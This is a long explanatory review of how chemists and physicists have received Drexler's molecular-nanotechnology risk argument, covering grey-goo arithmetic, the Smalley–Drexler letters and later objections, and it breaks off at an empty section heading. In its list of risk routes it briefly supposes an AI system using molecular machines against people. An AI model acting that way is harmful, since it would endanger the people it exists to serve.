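# How scientists have received the molecular-nanotechnology risk argument, and what its advocates did to its reputation

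## What molecular nanotechnology is and how the risk argument runs

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is a proposed method of making things with machines the size of large molecules. The machines would bring reactive molecules together at chosen positions to build objects from a plan that specifies the place of each atom. Nobody has built a working system. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed the idea in a scientific journal in 1981 and popularized it in his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. The book also warned that machines able to copy themselves might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

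Since 1986 a small group of advocates, most of them outside university chemistry and physics, has argued that the machines are possible and could cause a catastrophe. It is hard to say how seriously working scientists have taken this, because people on different sides have often used the same word for different things, and because the argument is a series of claims, only some of which a chemist can judge.

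### What the words mean

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a 2004 article for *Times Higher Education*, Drexler wrote that he introduced the word "nanotechnology" in 1986 for nanomachines that make atomically precise products. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, now uses the word more broadly, for the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief investigation by a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, notes that this definition includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and microscopes that can move single atoms. None of these is a programmable factory. Most of what is now called nanotechnology is research on materials, and the size of that field is no evidence for or against Drexler's proposal.

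The 1986 proposal centred on the assembler, a very small, mobile machine that would bond atoms or molecules into planned structures, possibly including copies of itself. Drexler later preferred a narrower idea, atomically precise manufacturing (APM), in which the machinery sits inside a nanofactory, a fixed apparatus the size of a desktop device or larger. The nanofactory would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Rows of tiny devices, driven by motors and gears, would then guide those molecules into place by following a data file, much as a 3D printer does.

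Both designs depend on mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the parts that react. In ordinary synthesis, heat moves molecules around in a solution until two collide at the right angle and with enough energy to react. Chemists control the outcome by choosing molecules that will react at one site and not at another. A mechanosynthetic device would instead control where the reaction happens by holding a reactive molecule and pressing it against a chosen spot.

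The difference between the assembler and the nanofactory matters for judging critics. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler considers the evidence for APM stronger than the evidence for the assemblers he described in 1986, and he has suggested that several prominent criticisms rest on misunderstandings of his work. He is only partly right. He dismisses the phrase "atom by atom" as a technically inaccurate popularisation, but he used it himself in *Engines of Creation* to describe how an assembler's arm would work. The term "universal assembler" also comes from that book, where it appears in a section heading, although the text concedes that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

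### Drexler's three founding texts

Drexler published his first paper on the subject while at the Space Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He later founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, and worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler's *About the Author* gives his present post as Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, where he studies the geopolitics of advanced AI and other technologies.

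Drexler's *Molecular engineering* (1981), published in the chemistry section of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, started from the fact that cells already contain molecular machinery. Bacteria turn their flagella with a reversible rotary motor, and the ribosome, which makes proteins, assembles itself from more than 50 separate protein molecules. Drexler argued that if engineers could design new proteins, they could build machines from them. Chemists at the time could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler answered that an engineer does not need to. A protein of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ different sequences, and even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, the engineer would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

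Protein machines were only the beginning of the path. They work in water at moderate temperatures, which restricts what they can make, so Drexler proposed to use them to build a second generation of machines out of compact, strongly bonded structures that could operate dry, hot or cold. To deny that all this was feasible, he wrote, one must hold that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot consist of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. He was open about the kind of argument this was: it went by close analogy with things that nature and engineers had already done, and he offered no mathematical proof. The analogy is a good one for the protein stage. It is a good deal looser for the dry machines, because no organism contains anything like them, and those machines carry most of the weight in what came later. (Drexler's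 reply was that evolution can reach only what small steps allow, so that the absence of a machine from nature proves nothing. Nature has no wheeled vehicles either.)

*Engines of Creation* presented the idea to general readers. Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a technical survey by two researchers sympathetic to MNT, reproduces his sketch of an assembler: a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, conveyors that bring molecules to it, and a tape whose bumps encode the arm's movements.

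The technical case came six years later. Drexler (1992), in *Nanosystems*, a book that grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, treated molecules as mechanical parts and calculated how heat, quantum uncertainty, friction and radiation damage would affect them. A review on Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes the claim with which he introduced his list of capabilities, that they "appear to be both physically possible and practically realizable". Among them are these:

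| Capability | Claimed value |
|---|---|
| Precision in positioning reactive molecules | about 0.1 nanometres |
| Mechanosynthetic operations | more than a million per device per second |
| Time to assemble a 1 kg object | under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) |
| Time for a production system to double its own capital stock | under 10,000 seconds |

Drexler calls the process of building a kilogram-scale object from molecules convergent assembly. The smallest machines make blocks, larger machines join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on. Freitas and Merkle quote him explaining that if robots at each level join a thousand pieces, only ten levels separate a car from its molecules.

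In an appendix to *Nanosystems*, Drexler describes the book's method, which he called theoretical applied science. It aims to work out what known physical law permits by studying devices that nobody can yet make. The book has none of the experiments a chemist would expect, and readers have disagreed since its publication about whether that is a defect or simply the nature of the exercise.

### The steps of the argument

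Put as a series of claims, the case that MNT is dangerous runs as follows:

1. Machines that build with atomic precision, including more machines of their own kind, are physically possible.
2. Someone, or an AI system, could in practice build them.
3. They would allow destruction on a mass scale, whether (a) by an accident with self-replicating machines, (b) by weapons and the arms races that produce them, or (c) by an AI system's use of them against people.
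4. Defence would come too late.

The argument succeeds only if all four numbered claims are true, but any one of the lettered routes is enough to establish the third. A proof that mechanosynthesis cannot work would therefore defeat the whole argument, whereas ruling out runaway replicators would not remove the risk from weapons.

Whether molecular machines are physically possible is a question for chemistry and physics. A molecular tool would have to pick up a reactive group, place it, let go, and repeat this a billion times without gumming up or overheating. Whether anyone could build the machines is also partly a question for chemistry, since there has to be some route from present tools to the first working device. It also depends on engineering, money and persistence and, if the builder is an AI system, on what that system could do in the physical world.

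Chemistry is much less useful for judging the harm. The accident route does depend on it, and on some ecology, because a replicator loose in a forest would have to find energy and raw materials there. The weapons route involves hardly any chemistry once one accepts that the factory could be built. Open Philanthropy guessed that such a factory might produce new kinds of drones and make centrifuges for enriching uranium far easier to produce, and that small groups as well as states might use it. Mark Gubrud, in a paper that the Foresight Institute keeps in its archive, argued that molecular manufacturing combined with automated military production would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Neither rival could risk starting its build-up second, and with large forces in close contact at sea and in space, the side that struck first would gain an advantage. Organic chemists have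 no special authority on this strategic argument, or on whether defence would come in time, which depends on monitoring, politics and the speed of events.

A chemist who says the machines are impossible is speaking from expertise, and if the chemist is right, they pose no danger. A chemist who accepts that they are possible has conceded only the first claim of the risk argument, though both sides have at times taken such a concession to mean more than it does.

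### One machine, ten hours

The best-known calculation in *Engines of Creation* is an estimate of how fast a replicator could copy itself. Drexler adds up the atoms in its parts: several arms of about a million atoms each, a tape reader, chemical processors, and a simple computer of perhaps 100 million atoms. The total is less than 150 million, which he rounds up to a billion to leave a wide margin. A machine that places a million atoms per second would need 1,000 seconds, just under 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself.

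If only the original machine did any building, ten hours would yield 36 copies. But each copy builds too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, hence 36 doublings:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

or about 69 billion machines. They would still be hard to see. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would come to less than two milligrams. Another 30 doublings, a little over eight hours, would take it past a tonne, which agrees with Drexler's remark that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day.

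The arithmetic is right, but it establishes little on its own because the result depends on what the calculation holds fixed. The fastest bacteria, which Drexler himself uses as a comparison, divide every 15 to 20 minutes. They have not covered the Earth, because they run out of things they can digest.

Drexler's doubling calculation assumes a constant supply of feedstock. His replicator floats "in a bottle of chemicals", and the doubling time stays at 1,000 seconds only while every machine has the right molecules within reach. Freitas and Merkle use the term "Fallacy of the Substrate" for the mistake of describing a replicator without saying what it replicates from. A machine that can take apart leaves, soil and insects is much harder to design than one that works in a bottle of prepared chemicals.

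The energy supply must also double each time the population does, and the waste heat must be removed. Errors are another constraint. Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler thought one error in 10⁸ operations tolerable for an early, minimal assembler of some 20 million atoms, and expected one in 10¹⁵ from mature systems. If each atom takes one operation, the billion-atom replicator would contain about ten errors per copy at the early rate, while at the mature rate only about one copy in a million would contain any. Whether ten misplaced atoms would stop the machine depends on where they fall and how much redundancy the design includes, but the two rates differ enough that a replicator could work at one and be useless at the other.

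The fullest attempt to calculate how replicators would spread on the actual planet, rather than in a bottle, came from within the movement. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) assumed the machines were feasible and asked how quickly they could consume the biosphere. ("Ecophagy" is his term for what grey goo does.) He assumed a smaller and faster replicator than the one in the bottle example, with 70 million atoms and a replication time of 100 seconds, and estimated that the carbon in living things could supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of diamond-like machines. With no other limits, one such replicator would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, or roughly two hours.

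He then reintroduced the physical limits. Machines carried by the wind at ten metres per second would need about a month to spread from a single release, though releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes. Living matter contains so much less sulphur than the designs of the time that the shortage could slow replication by a factor of up to 41. Ordinary rock contains far too little energy to be a useful fuel. Heat was the most important constraint. At about 100 megajoules for each kilogram converted, replicators would need about 20 months to finish if they were to limit the warming they added to the planet to around 4°C. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to detect.

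Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early, and that devices capable of eating the biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. Early detection weakens the claim that defence would come too late, but only if somebody is watching and has countermeasures ready. Freitas also took his energy figures from designs that exist only on paper.

### The revision of 2004

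In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They mainly argued that molecular manufacturing does not need small free-floating machines that copy themselves, because simple robot arms fixed inside a larger factory would do the job better. The institute's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), compares an arm taken out of such a factory to a light bulb taken out of its socket. The factory would be about as mobile as a desktop printer and would run only on purified raw materials. Even the early machines leading up to it would be tools that could not operate by themselves.

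On Phoenix and Drexler's account, therefore, nobody has a practical reason to build anything like a runaway replicator. They did not rule one out, but said that it could come only from deliberate and difficult work and that policy should treat it as a more distant issue. Their chief concern was that a large and convenient manufacturing capacity could produce powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantity, and so lead to an arms race or war. In his article that month, Drexler called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and regretted giving it such a catchy name.

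The shift was more in what Drexler told the public than in the engineering. He said that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier, and *Nanosystems* does contain a factory design. But the shift considerably changed the risk argument, making accidents a minor concern and weapons the main one.

Growth is still exponential in the revised argument, as the paper's title indicates, because factories can make factories. A production system that doubled every 10,000 seconds, the upper limit given in *Nanosystems*, would grow about 400-fold in a day if its supplies lasted. A government in the middle of a crisis might find that alarming even without the threat of grey goo. The revised argument also depends on mechanosynthesis as much as the old one did. Phoenix and Drexler had answered people who feared an accident, but not chemists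 who doubted that the machines could work.

### Four grades of seriousness

It helps to distinguish four degrees of "taken seriously," because evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

An argument is *answered in print* when scientists with standing in a relevant field publish a reply, even a hostile one, that engages with its claims. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought the proposal was wrong, but he took it seriously in this sense by arguing with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

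Molecular nanotechnology is *judged possible in principle* when scientists who have examined it find no known physical law that rules it out. This judgment covers only whether the machines could exist, not whether anyone will build them soon, or ever, or whether they would be dangerous.

Molecular nanotechnology is *funded* when somebody pays for research towards the machines themselves, rather than towards nanomaterials. The US federal budget for 2015 provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, while Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort anywhere aimed at atomically precise manufacturing (APM).

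It is *acted on as a danger* when an institution spends money, makes rules or changes its plans because it finds the harm credible. The Open Philanthropy investigation falls at the low end of this grade. Its staff looked into APM as a possible global catastrophic risk that might deserve grants, but concluded that it did not yet pose a significant risk.

None of these depends on the others. For example, an agency can fund a step towards the machines without considering catastrophe, and a foundation can worry about machines that most chemists consider impossible.

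Scientists' dismissals are also hard to interpret because they can express a judgement about chemistry, a wish to protect a field's reputation, or both. Sociologists of science use the term "boundary work" for what people say and do to mark some claims or claimants as science and others as not science. Drexler, who had a stake in the dispute, in effect accused the newer nanotechnology fields of this in 2004, when he wrote that their efforts to dissociate themselves from grey goo had spurred false scientific denials of his original concepts. Calling a position "fringe" describes its standing with a field's institutions and leaves open whether it is true.

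## Technical objections from chemists and physicists, and the replies

The best-known technical objection came from Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won the Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. His article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* appeared in Scientific American's special issue on nanotechnology in September 2001. According to its subtitle, the answer to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive was "never".

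Smalley claimed that the machines were impossible. The physicists who took up the argument after him mostly made weaker claims, either that nobody has shown the machines would work or that nobody knows how to get from present tools to the first one. A reply that refutes Smalley often doesn't address these objections.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

In an argument that Hal Finney (2001) excerpted at length for a mailing list, Smalley pointed out that the electrons holding an atom in place respond to all the other atoms close by, so a robot arm that inserts one new atom also disturbs its neighbours. He inferred that the robot would have to control the neighbours too, and imagined it with an extra arm for each of them. But the arms are themselves made of atoms, and the region where the reaction happens is only about a nanometre across, so their fingers are too fat to fit. The fingers are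 also too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a fingertip will often not come off in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

He had been less absolute four years earlier. In a 1997 *Los Angeles Times* interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he gave the arithmetic behind the objection. Up to 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and each can move in three directions, so the builder has to control up to 60 motions. A bare finger could not do this, he said, but with a catalyst or an enzyme at the end of it, "then I think you can do it".

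The part of the objection about atoms sticking was older still. Garfinkel's (1990) *Critique of Nanotechnology*, an article in the *Whole Earth Review*, argued that a robot arm could easily pick up a lone atom but might not have the energy to release it. Drexler replied in the same issue that assemblers would not generally build one atom at a time. They would position reactive groups of atoms to within a tenth of a nanometre, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece. He admitted that his language had sometimes suggested otherwise.

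Drexler's side gave Smalley essentially the same answer. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants. A surface can hold one and a single tip can bring up the other, without many fingers, because the atoms within each molecule are already bonded together. They cited an experiment by Ho and Lee at Cornell University, who used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule, carry it to an iron atom and bond the two. Electric current lifted and released the molecule, so the experiment is better evidence for positioning than for mechanosynthesis in the strict sense. Freitas and Merkle also cited the ribosome, which adds amino acids to a protein in a programmed order and has neither problem.

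I think the fat-fingers argument fails as a proof of impossibility, because it refutes only a machine with one finger per atom, which Drexler had disowned in print eleven years earlier. The sticky-fingers argument is stronger, because any tool that carries a reactive group must eventually release it, but whether it can depends on the particular bonds. Drexler's proposed tool for depositing carbon pushes a reactive carbon group into a strained bond on the workpiece, then turns through 90 degrees. The twist breaks half of the double bond that ties the group to the tool, and a pull breaks the rest. This is a definite answer to the release problem for one reaction, and the ribosome is an answer for one family of reactions. How many other reactions have an answer remains an open question.

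### Four letters in 2003

In 2003 Drexler wrote an open letter to Smalley, which the Foresight Institute posted on its website and sent to several dozen researchers, decision makers and journalists. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) published the letter and three others that December in *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society.

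In his letter, Drexler accused Smalley of misrepresenting him in public. He wrote that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, "neither have nor need" the fingers Smalley had attacked, and that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms. "Always" is too strong, given what he had conceded in 1990. He suggested that Smalley was denying that assemblers were possible to protect research funding, and asked him to support an independent scientific review. He ended by quoting Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

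Smalley apologized for any offence and said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started him in nanotechnology. He then said that both men now agreed the fingers would never work, and asked what an assembler would use instead. Drexler had mentioned enzymes and ribosomes. Smalley granted that something like them could do precise chemistry, but asked where the robot would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one. He also argued that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that needed no water, Smalley wrote, chemists had missed it for centuries, and he asked Drexler to "tell us about this new chemistry".

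This is Smalley's best letter, because it poses a real dilemma. A machine that works in water can make only a limited range of things, and nobody knows the chemistry of one that works without it. He overstated the first problem, since some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. The Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial* reprinted a statement in which the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology disputed his limits on enzyme chemistry. His objection to dry machines does not depend on what enzymes can do.

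Drexler replied that his nanofactory would be a dry machine, with no enzymes, living cells or swarms of replicating robots. It would rely on mechanosynthesis, which he also called machine-phase chemistry, and would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Chemical groups fixed beside the reacting ones could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. He argued from transition-state theory, the standard account of reaction rates, that well-chosen reactants would combine millions of times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer operate. He also observed that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. That is a fair answer to Smalley's list of materials, though it does not show that a positioned tool could make them. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* for the supporting analysis.

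In his last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler had abandoned their discussion of real chemistry. A robot arm that pushes two molecules together will produce a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one. To produce the right one, the atoms have to follow a particular path through a many-dimensional space, and the arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose different conditions or a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of combinations that work would be anything but "a very, very short list".

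Smalley then argued, much less convincingly, that Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy showed that he implicitly agreed the idea could not work. He ended the letter by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Nearly half of the 30 best essays they had written beforehand assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. This complaint has no bearing on whether the chemistry works.

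Drexler and Smalley were partly arguing about different things. Drexler brought up enzymes as an example of positioning without fingers, and Smalley took them to be the tool Drexler was proposing. Smalley was attacking the small self-copying robot of 1986, while Drexler was defending a fixed factory. Smalley asked what happens at the reaction site, and much of Drexler's reply concerned computers, conveyors and redundancy. Drexler's supporters treated Smalley's remark about enzymes as a major concession; The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* presents it as a point on which Smalley "now agrees". But Smalley had already said much the same in 1997, and the precise chemistry of enzymes does not show that a dry factory is possible.

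The "very short list" is the part of Smalley's case that holds up. It is a claim that something has not been shown, although he presented it as part of a proof of impossibility. Experiments can also test it, since each reaction that works reliably under mechanical control makes the list longer.

### How far heat moves the tip

An older objection concerns heat. Robert Silby, a chemist at MIT, told Garfinkel that Drexler treated molecules as mechanical parts although "molecules are not rigid". They vibrate and bend. A tool tip that shakes by more than the distance between neighbouring atoms cannot target just one of them.

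The size of the shaking is easy to estimate. Treat the tip as a weight on a spring of stiffness kₛ. At absolute temperature T, heat gives the spring an average energy of ½kT in each direction of movement, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A spring displaced by a distance x stores ½kₛx². Setting the averages equal gives the typical displacement, σ:

½kₛσ² = ½kT, so σ = √(kT/kₛ)

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre:

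σ = √(4.14 × 10⁻²¹ / 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres

The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.154 nanometres long, more than seven times that distance. So a stiff enough tip can pick out a site at room temperature, and Silby's observation, though true, does not rule the machines out.

The result depends heavily on the stiffness. Springs joined end to end are less stiff than any one of them alone, so an arm with ten joints of 10 newtons per metre each has an overall stiffness of only 1 newton per metre, and its tip wanders by 0.064 nanometres. The tip of this arm is more than 0.1 nanometres out of place in a given direction about one eighth of the time, compared with about one millionth of the time for a tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre.

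Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, made a related point in late 2005, when he set out six challenges for molecular nanotechnology on his blog, Soft Machines. He accepted that *Nanosystems* handles thermal noise correctly and that the positioning error at the tip can be smaller than an atom. He called this necessary but doubted that it was sufficient. The book applies the calculation to only one engineering design, a molecular positioner. A factory has many moving parts, and their mountings shake too, but simulations of such machines usually hold the supports fixed.

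Calculations of this kind predict where the tip will be, but not which bond will form when it arrives. Even a perfectly placed tool may produce the wrong product, or the surface beneath it may have changed shape. Accuracy at one tip also does not mean that thousands of parts will work together.

### Biology as evidence for both sides

Drexler's strongest argument has always been that cells are full of molecular machines. Jones accepted this point and used it to argue against Drexler's design. At the University of Nottingham on 26 August 2005, he and Saul Tendler, a pharmacy professor there, debated two advocates, John Storrs Hall of the software company Nanorex and David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Many in the audience were surface scientists attending a summer school. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005) published the transcript in *Nanotechnology*.

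Jones argued that biology's machines obey a different working equation from a pump or a gearbox. In ordinary mechanical engineering, force equals mass times acceleration:

F = ma

A protein in water has almost no inertia. The force on it goes into overcoming drag, while surrounding molecules knock it about at random:

F = γv + ξ(t)

Here γ is a friction coefficient, v is velocity and ξ(t) is the random knocks. An engineer might use the stiffest materials available to suppress this shaking, but cells make use of it. A muscle protein changes shape because water molecules collide with it, and parts of a cell assemble themselves because random motion lets them try many arrangements until matching surfaces stick. Jones put the efficiency of ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, at more than 95 per cent.

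Hall drew the opposite lesson from the same enzyme, ATP synthase, which has a motor and a shaft that carries torque. Bacteria also have propellers, but larger animals such as fish, cats and dogs have neither propellers nor wheels. He argued that if evolution produced rotating machinery only at the smallest scale, physics at that scale may favour mechanical engineering. His argument weakens any suggestion that nanoscale machines cannot look mechanical. But the bacterial motor is soft and wet, so it offers little support for stiff machines in a vacuum.

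Jones had written in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* that Drexler's approach contradicts no law of physics, but works "against the grain" of the nanoworld and is the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology. At Nottingham he could imagine it working in an ultrahigh vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but he was more doubtful about a machine that had to operate in the human body.

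George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, made a similar argument in the issue of *Scientific American* that carried Smalley's article. According to csy's summary for Slashdot readers, *The Evolution of Nanomachinery* (2001), he doubted the mechanical assembler and expected biology and chemistry to show how to build nanomachines. The Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* reports that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing answered both him and Smalley. An argument that biology offers a better design gives chemists a good reason to work on something else, but it does not show that a mechanical assembler is impossible.

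### Surfaces, friction and contamination

Jones's most specific objections concern the surfaces of machine parts. Atoms at a crystal's surface lack some of the neighbours that atoms inside it have, so they often shift into a new pattern, which surface scientists call reconstruction. The gears and bearings in the published designs are so small that much of each part is surface, and many contain strained bonds. Their designers used software based on the assumption that a structure will be stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Jones thought this assumption questionable because the stable form of some small diamond clusters has a coating of graphite-like carbon.

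A part can be useful without being in its most stable form. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, but diamond persists because the energy barrier to conversion is so high. Whether a gear keeps its structure depends on the height of its own barrier and how much energy the running machine supplies to overcome it. Jones therefore asked for quantum-chemical calculations on actual parts, followed by simulations in which bonds can break.

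Friction is one source of that energy. He accepted that clean diamond surfaces should slide over each other easily, but where he could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. The machines would pack a large area of sliding surface into a small volume and run at high power, so even low friction might heat them enough to make unstable parts rearrange. Hall replied at Nottingham that a good design can keep the useful motion from turning into heat, with an efficiency of well over 99 per cent, but that a bad design would overheat in milliseconds. Forrest cited measurements of very low friction between nested carbon nanotubes.

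The exchange was mostly about simulations, and the audience was suspicious of them. Peter Feibelman asked how far anyone could trust the force fields, the simplified rules such programs use for the forces between atoms, because in his experience they were typically terrible. "That's pretty true," Hall replied. He said he was developing a better force field but would not trust his life to it before experiments had checked it. As a simple test, Jones suggested checking whether a simulation can reproduce the way real surfaces reconstruct.

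Jones thought contamination was a more serious problem than friction. The machines would have to run in a sealed space containing only the intended molecules, because a stray one could set off uncontrolled reactions between moving parts. Yet a factory has to take in raw material and send out products. Forrest showed a design for a sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule. It would carry that kind inside and leave the rest behind. The advocates' main evidence that such a device could work is that cell membranes contain selective pumps. But those pumps are flexible and let some wrong molecules through without harming the cell, whereas the sealed factory would have to exclude water and oxygen almost completely.

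Forrest agreed that keeping contamination out is very difficult with present technology, but he thought it would become possible with machines that build with atomic precision. That may be right about a mature factory, but the first one would have to be built without such machines.

### Which reactions, with which tools

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham whose group moves single molecules with scanning probe microscopes, asked what an experimenter would have to do. Late in 2004 Jones published Moriarty's letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* on Soft Machines, and the correspondence that followed runs to 56 pages. In the letter, Moriarty examined Freitas's proposal for making the first tool, which was to grow a diamond crystal in the shape of an inverted pyramid around a tool molecule, so that a microscope could hold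 the crystal as a handle.

Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into an inverted pyramid. The experiment that Freitas cited had grown diamond from seed molecules, but not in that shape. Phoenix answered that Freitas had a second method, in which a broken microscope tip comes down on the tool molecule and bonds to it. But Freitas had called the result an inferior tool, with poor control over the position and orientation of the attached molecule, and Moriarty agreed. An uncertainty of about one atom in the tool's position makes atomic precision hard to achieve.

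He also worried about reliability. In simulation, one of the tools that Freitas and Merkle had studied successfully placed a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface about 20 per cent of the time. Moriarty had sketched a seven-step sequence for a basic piece of mechanosynthesis. If each step succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the sequence would succeed about once in 78,000 attempts. This estimate is pessimistic, since other tools may do better and a machine might detect a failure and try again. But the machine would then need a way to recognize and undo each kind of mistake, and someone would have to find the additional reactions this requires.

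Moriarty also applied a version of the fat-fingers problem to a reaction proposed in *Nanosystems*, which uses two tips at once to remove a tightly held hydrogen atom. One tip loosens the hydrogen by bonding to the carbon beneath it, while the other comes in at right angles and takes the hydrogen away. The two targets are only a few tenths of a nanometre apart. In Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, the post that released the full correspondence, Moriarty argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would get in each other's way. Sharpened diamond tips at the time had a radius of about 30 nanometres.

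Finney, who was following the argument, objected that the reaction belongs to a mature technology and can't be judged by the tips available in 2005. He was right that to show the reaction is impossible, Moriarty would have to show that nobody could ever make a thin enough tip. By Moriarty's account, Drexler himself replied that the reaction was not essential and another could replace it. This habit, which Jones described as "if x doesn't work, we'll try y", frustrated the critics most. Each substitution is reasonable, but each also narrows the range of things the machine was supposed to make.

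Moriarty disagreed mainly about the range of materials an assembler could make. In his introduction to the Nottingham transcript, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules a "demonstrably valid concept". But he found that *Nanosystems* lacked the "machine language", the detailed chemical steps for each material. At the time, no one had carried out even the simplest step, the mechanical removal of one hydrogen atom. Jones, in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, gave an example of such a routine: uncap a point on the surface, fetch a building block, bond it there, and cap the surface again if necessary. The routine works only if the surrounding surface stays in place. Drexler had chosen hydrogen-covered diamond partly for that reason, and Moriarty thought the choice clever. But he did not see how anyone could extend the routine to nearly every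 other material, and he called it fundamentally flawed to claim that an assembler could make virtually anything.

The Foresight Institute's *MNT Soft Machines debate continues* answered for the advocates that the range of materials should broaden with time, and that there is no clear reason why a material could exist but be impossible for molecular machines to make. Moriarty has the stronger argument, because a structure can be stable when finished without being stable at every stage of its construction. But his objection weakens the promise of universal abundance more than it weakens the argument about risk. A factory confined to diamond-like materials could still be dangerous if it could make weapons and more factories from them.

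### Impossible, not shown, or no route

Freitas and Merkle pointed out that one working design would prove that assemblers are possible, whereas a proof of impossibility has to rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. This logic is sound, and it is the main reason Smalley's "never" is unjustified. However, it also means that no number of failed proposals can refute the claim that assemblers are possible, so the lack of a refutation is weak evidence that the claim is true.

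Of these critics, Smalley was alone in arguing that the assembler itself is impossible. Moriarty thought this only of a machine that can build almost anything from almost any material. He objected to the narrower proposal because nobody had shown which reactions would work, and in 2014 he told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing is probably feasible in principle for a relatively narrow range of materials. Jones also objected that nobody had demonstrated the proposal's claims about friction, the stability of parts and the sealed environment. According to the summary above, Whitesides doubted the mechanical design and preferred a different one.

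Jones and Moriarty also saw no route from present tools to the first factory. Freitas hoped to get there by improving scanning probe microscopes until they could carry out true mechanosynthesis. Drexler preferred the path he had laid out in 1981, from soft machines in water to stiff, dry ones. Jones objected that the two environments are incompatible, as are the two ways of designing machines, and he could not see how anyone would get from one to the other. He allowed, though, that it is hard to judge a plan nobody has written down in detail. Moriarty found no strategy in *Nanosystems* for getting from a first diamond device in a vacuum to the later stages. He warned that one successful cycle of mechanosynthesis would not "open the flood gates".

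Hall replied at Nottingham that the work will be long and hard but each step seems feasible, and that the main trouble is a shortage of people working on it. Nothing said in the debate refutes him, but the lack of a known obstacle means less when so few people have tried the steps. Moriarty thought the way to settle the matter was to try them. He offered to attempt a plausible reaction in his own laboratory if someone could specify one, and later took up such experiments. He and Freitas agreed to continue their correspondence in private and to submit any results to a peer-reviewed journal. Moriarty asked readers not to take this as an endorsement, since the correspondence had made him more critical of Drexler's larger vision. In 2014 he thought that, optimistically, microscopes might build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom in about 30 years, but by a method that would not scale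 up.

Little seems to have been published on these objections since 2015. The most direct later treatment is *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots deadly threat or dead end*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations and says that mechanosynthesis is not their speciality. The essay draws on answers from Moriarty for the experimental side, so it updates the discussion but does not add a second experimentalist's independent judgement.

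## What expert panels, interviews and surveys found

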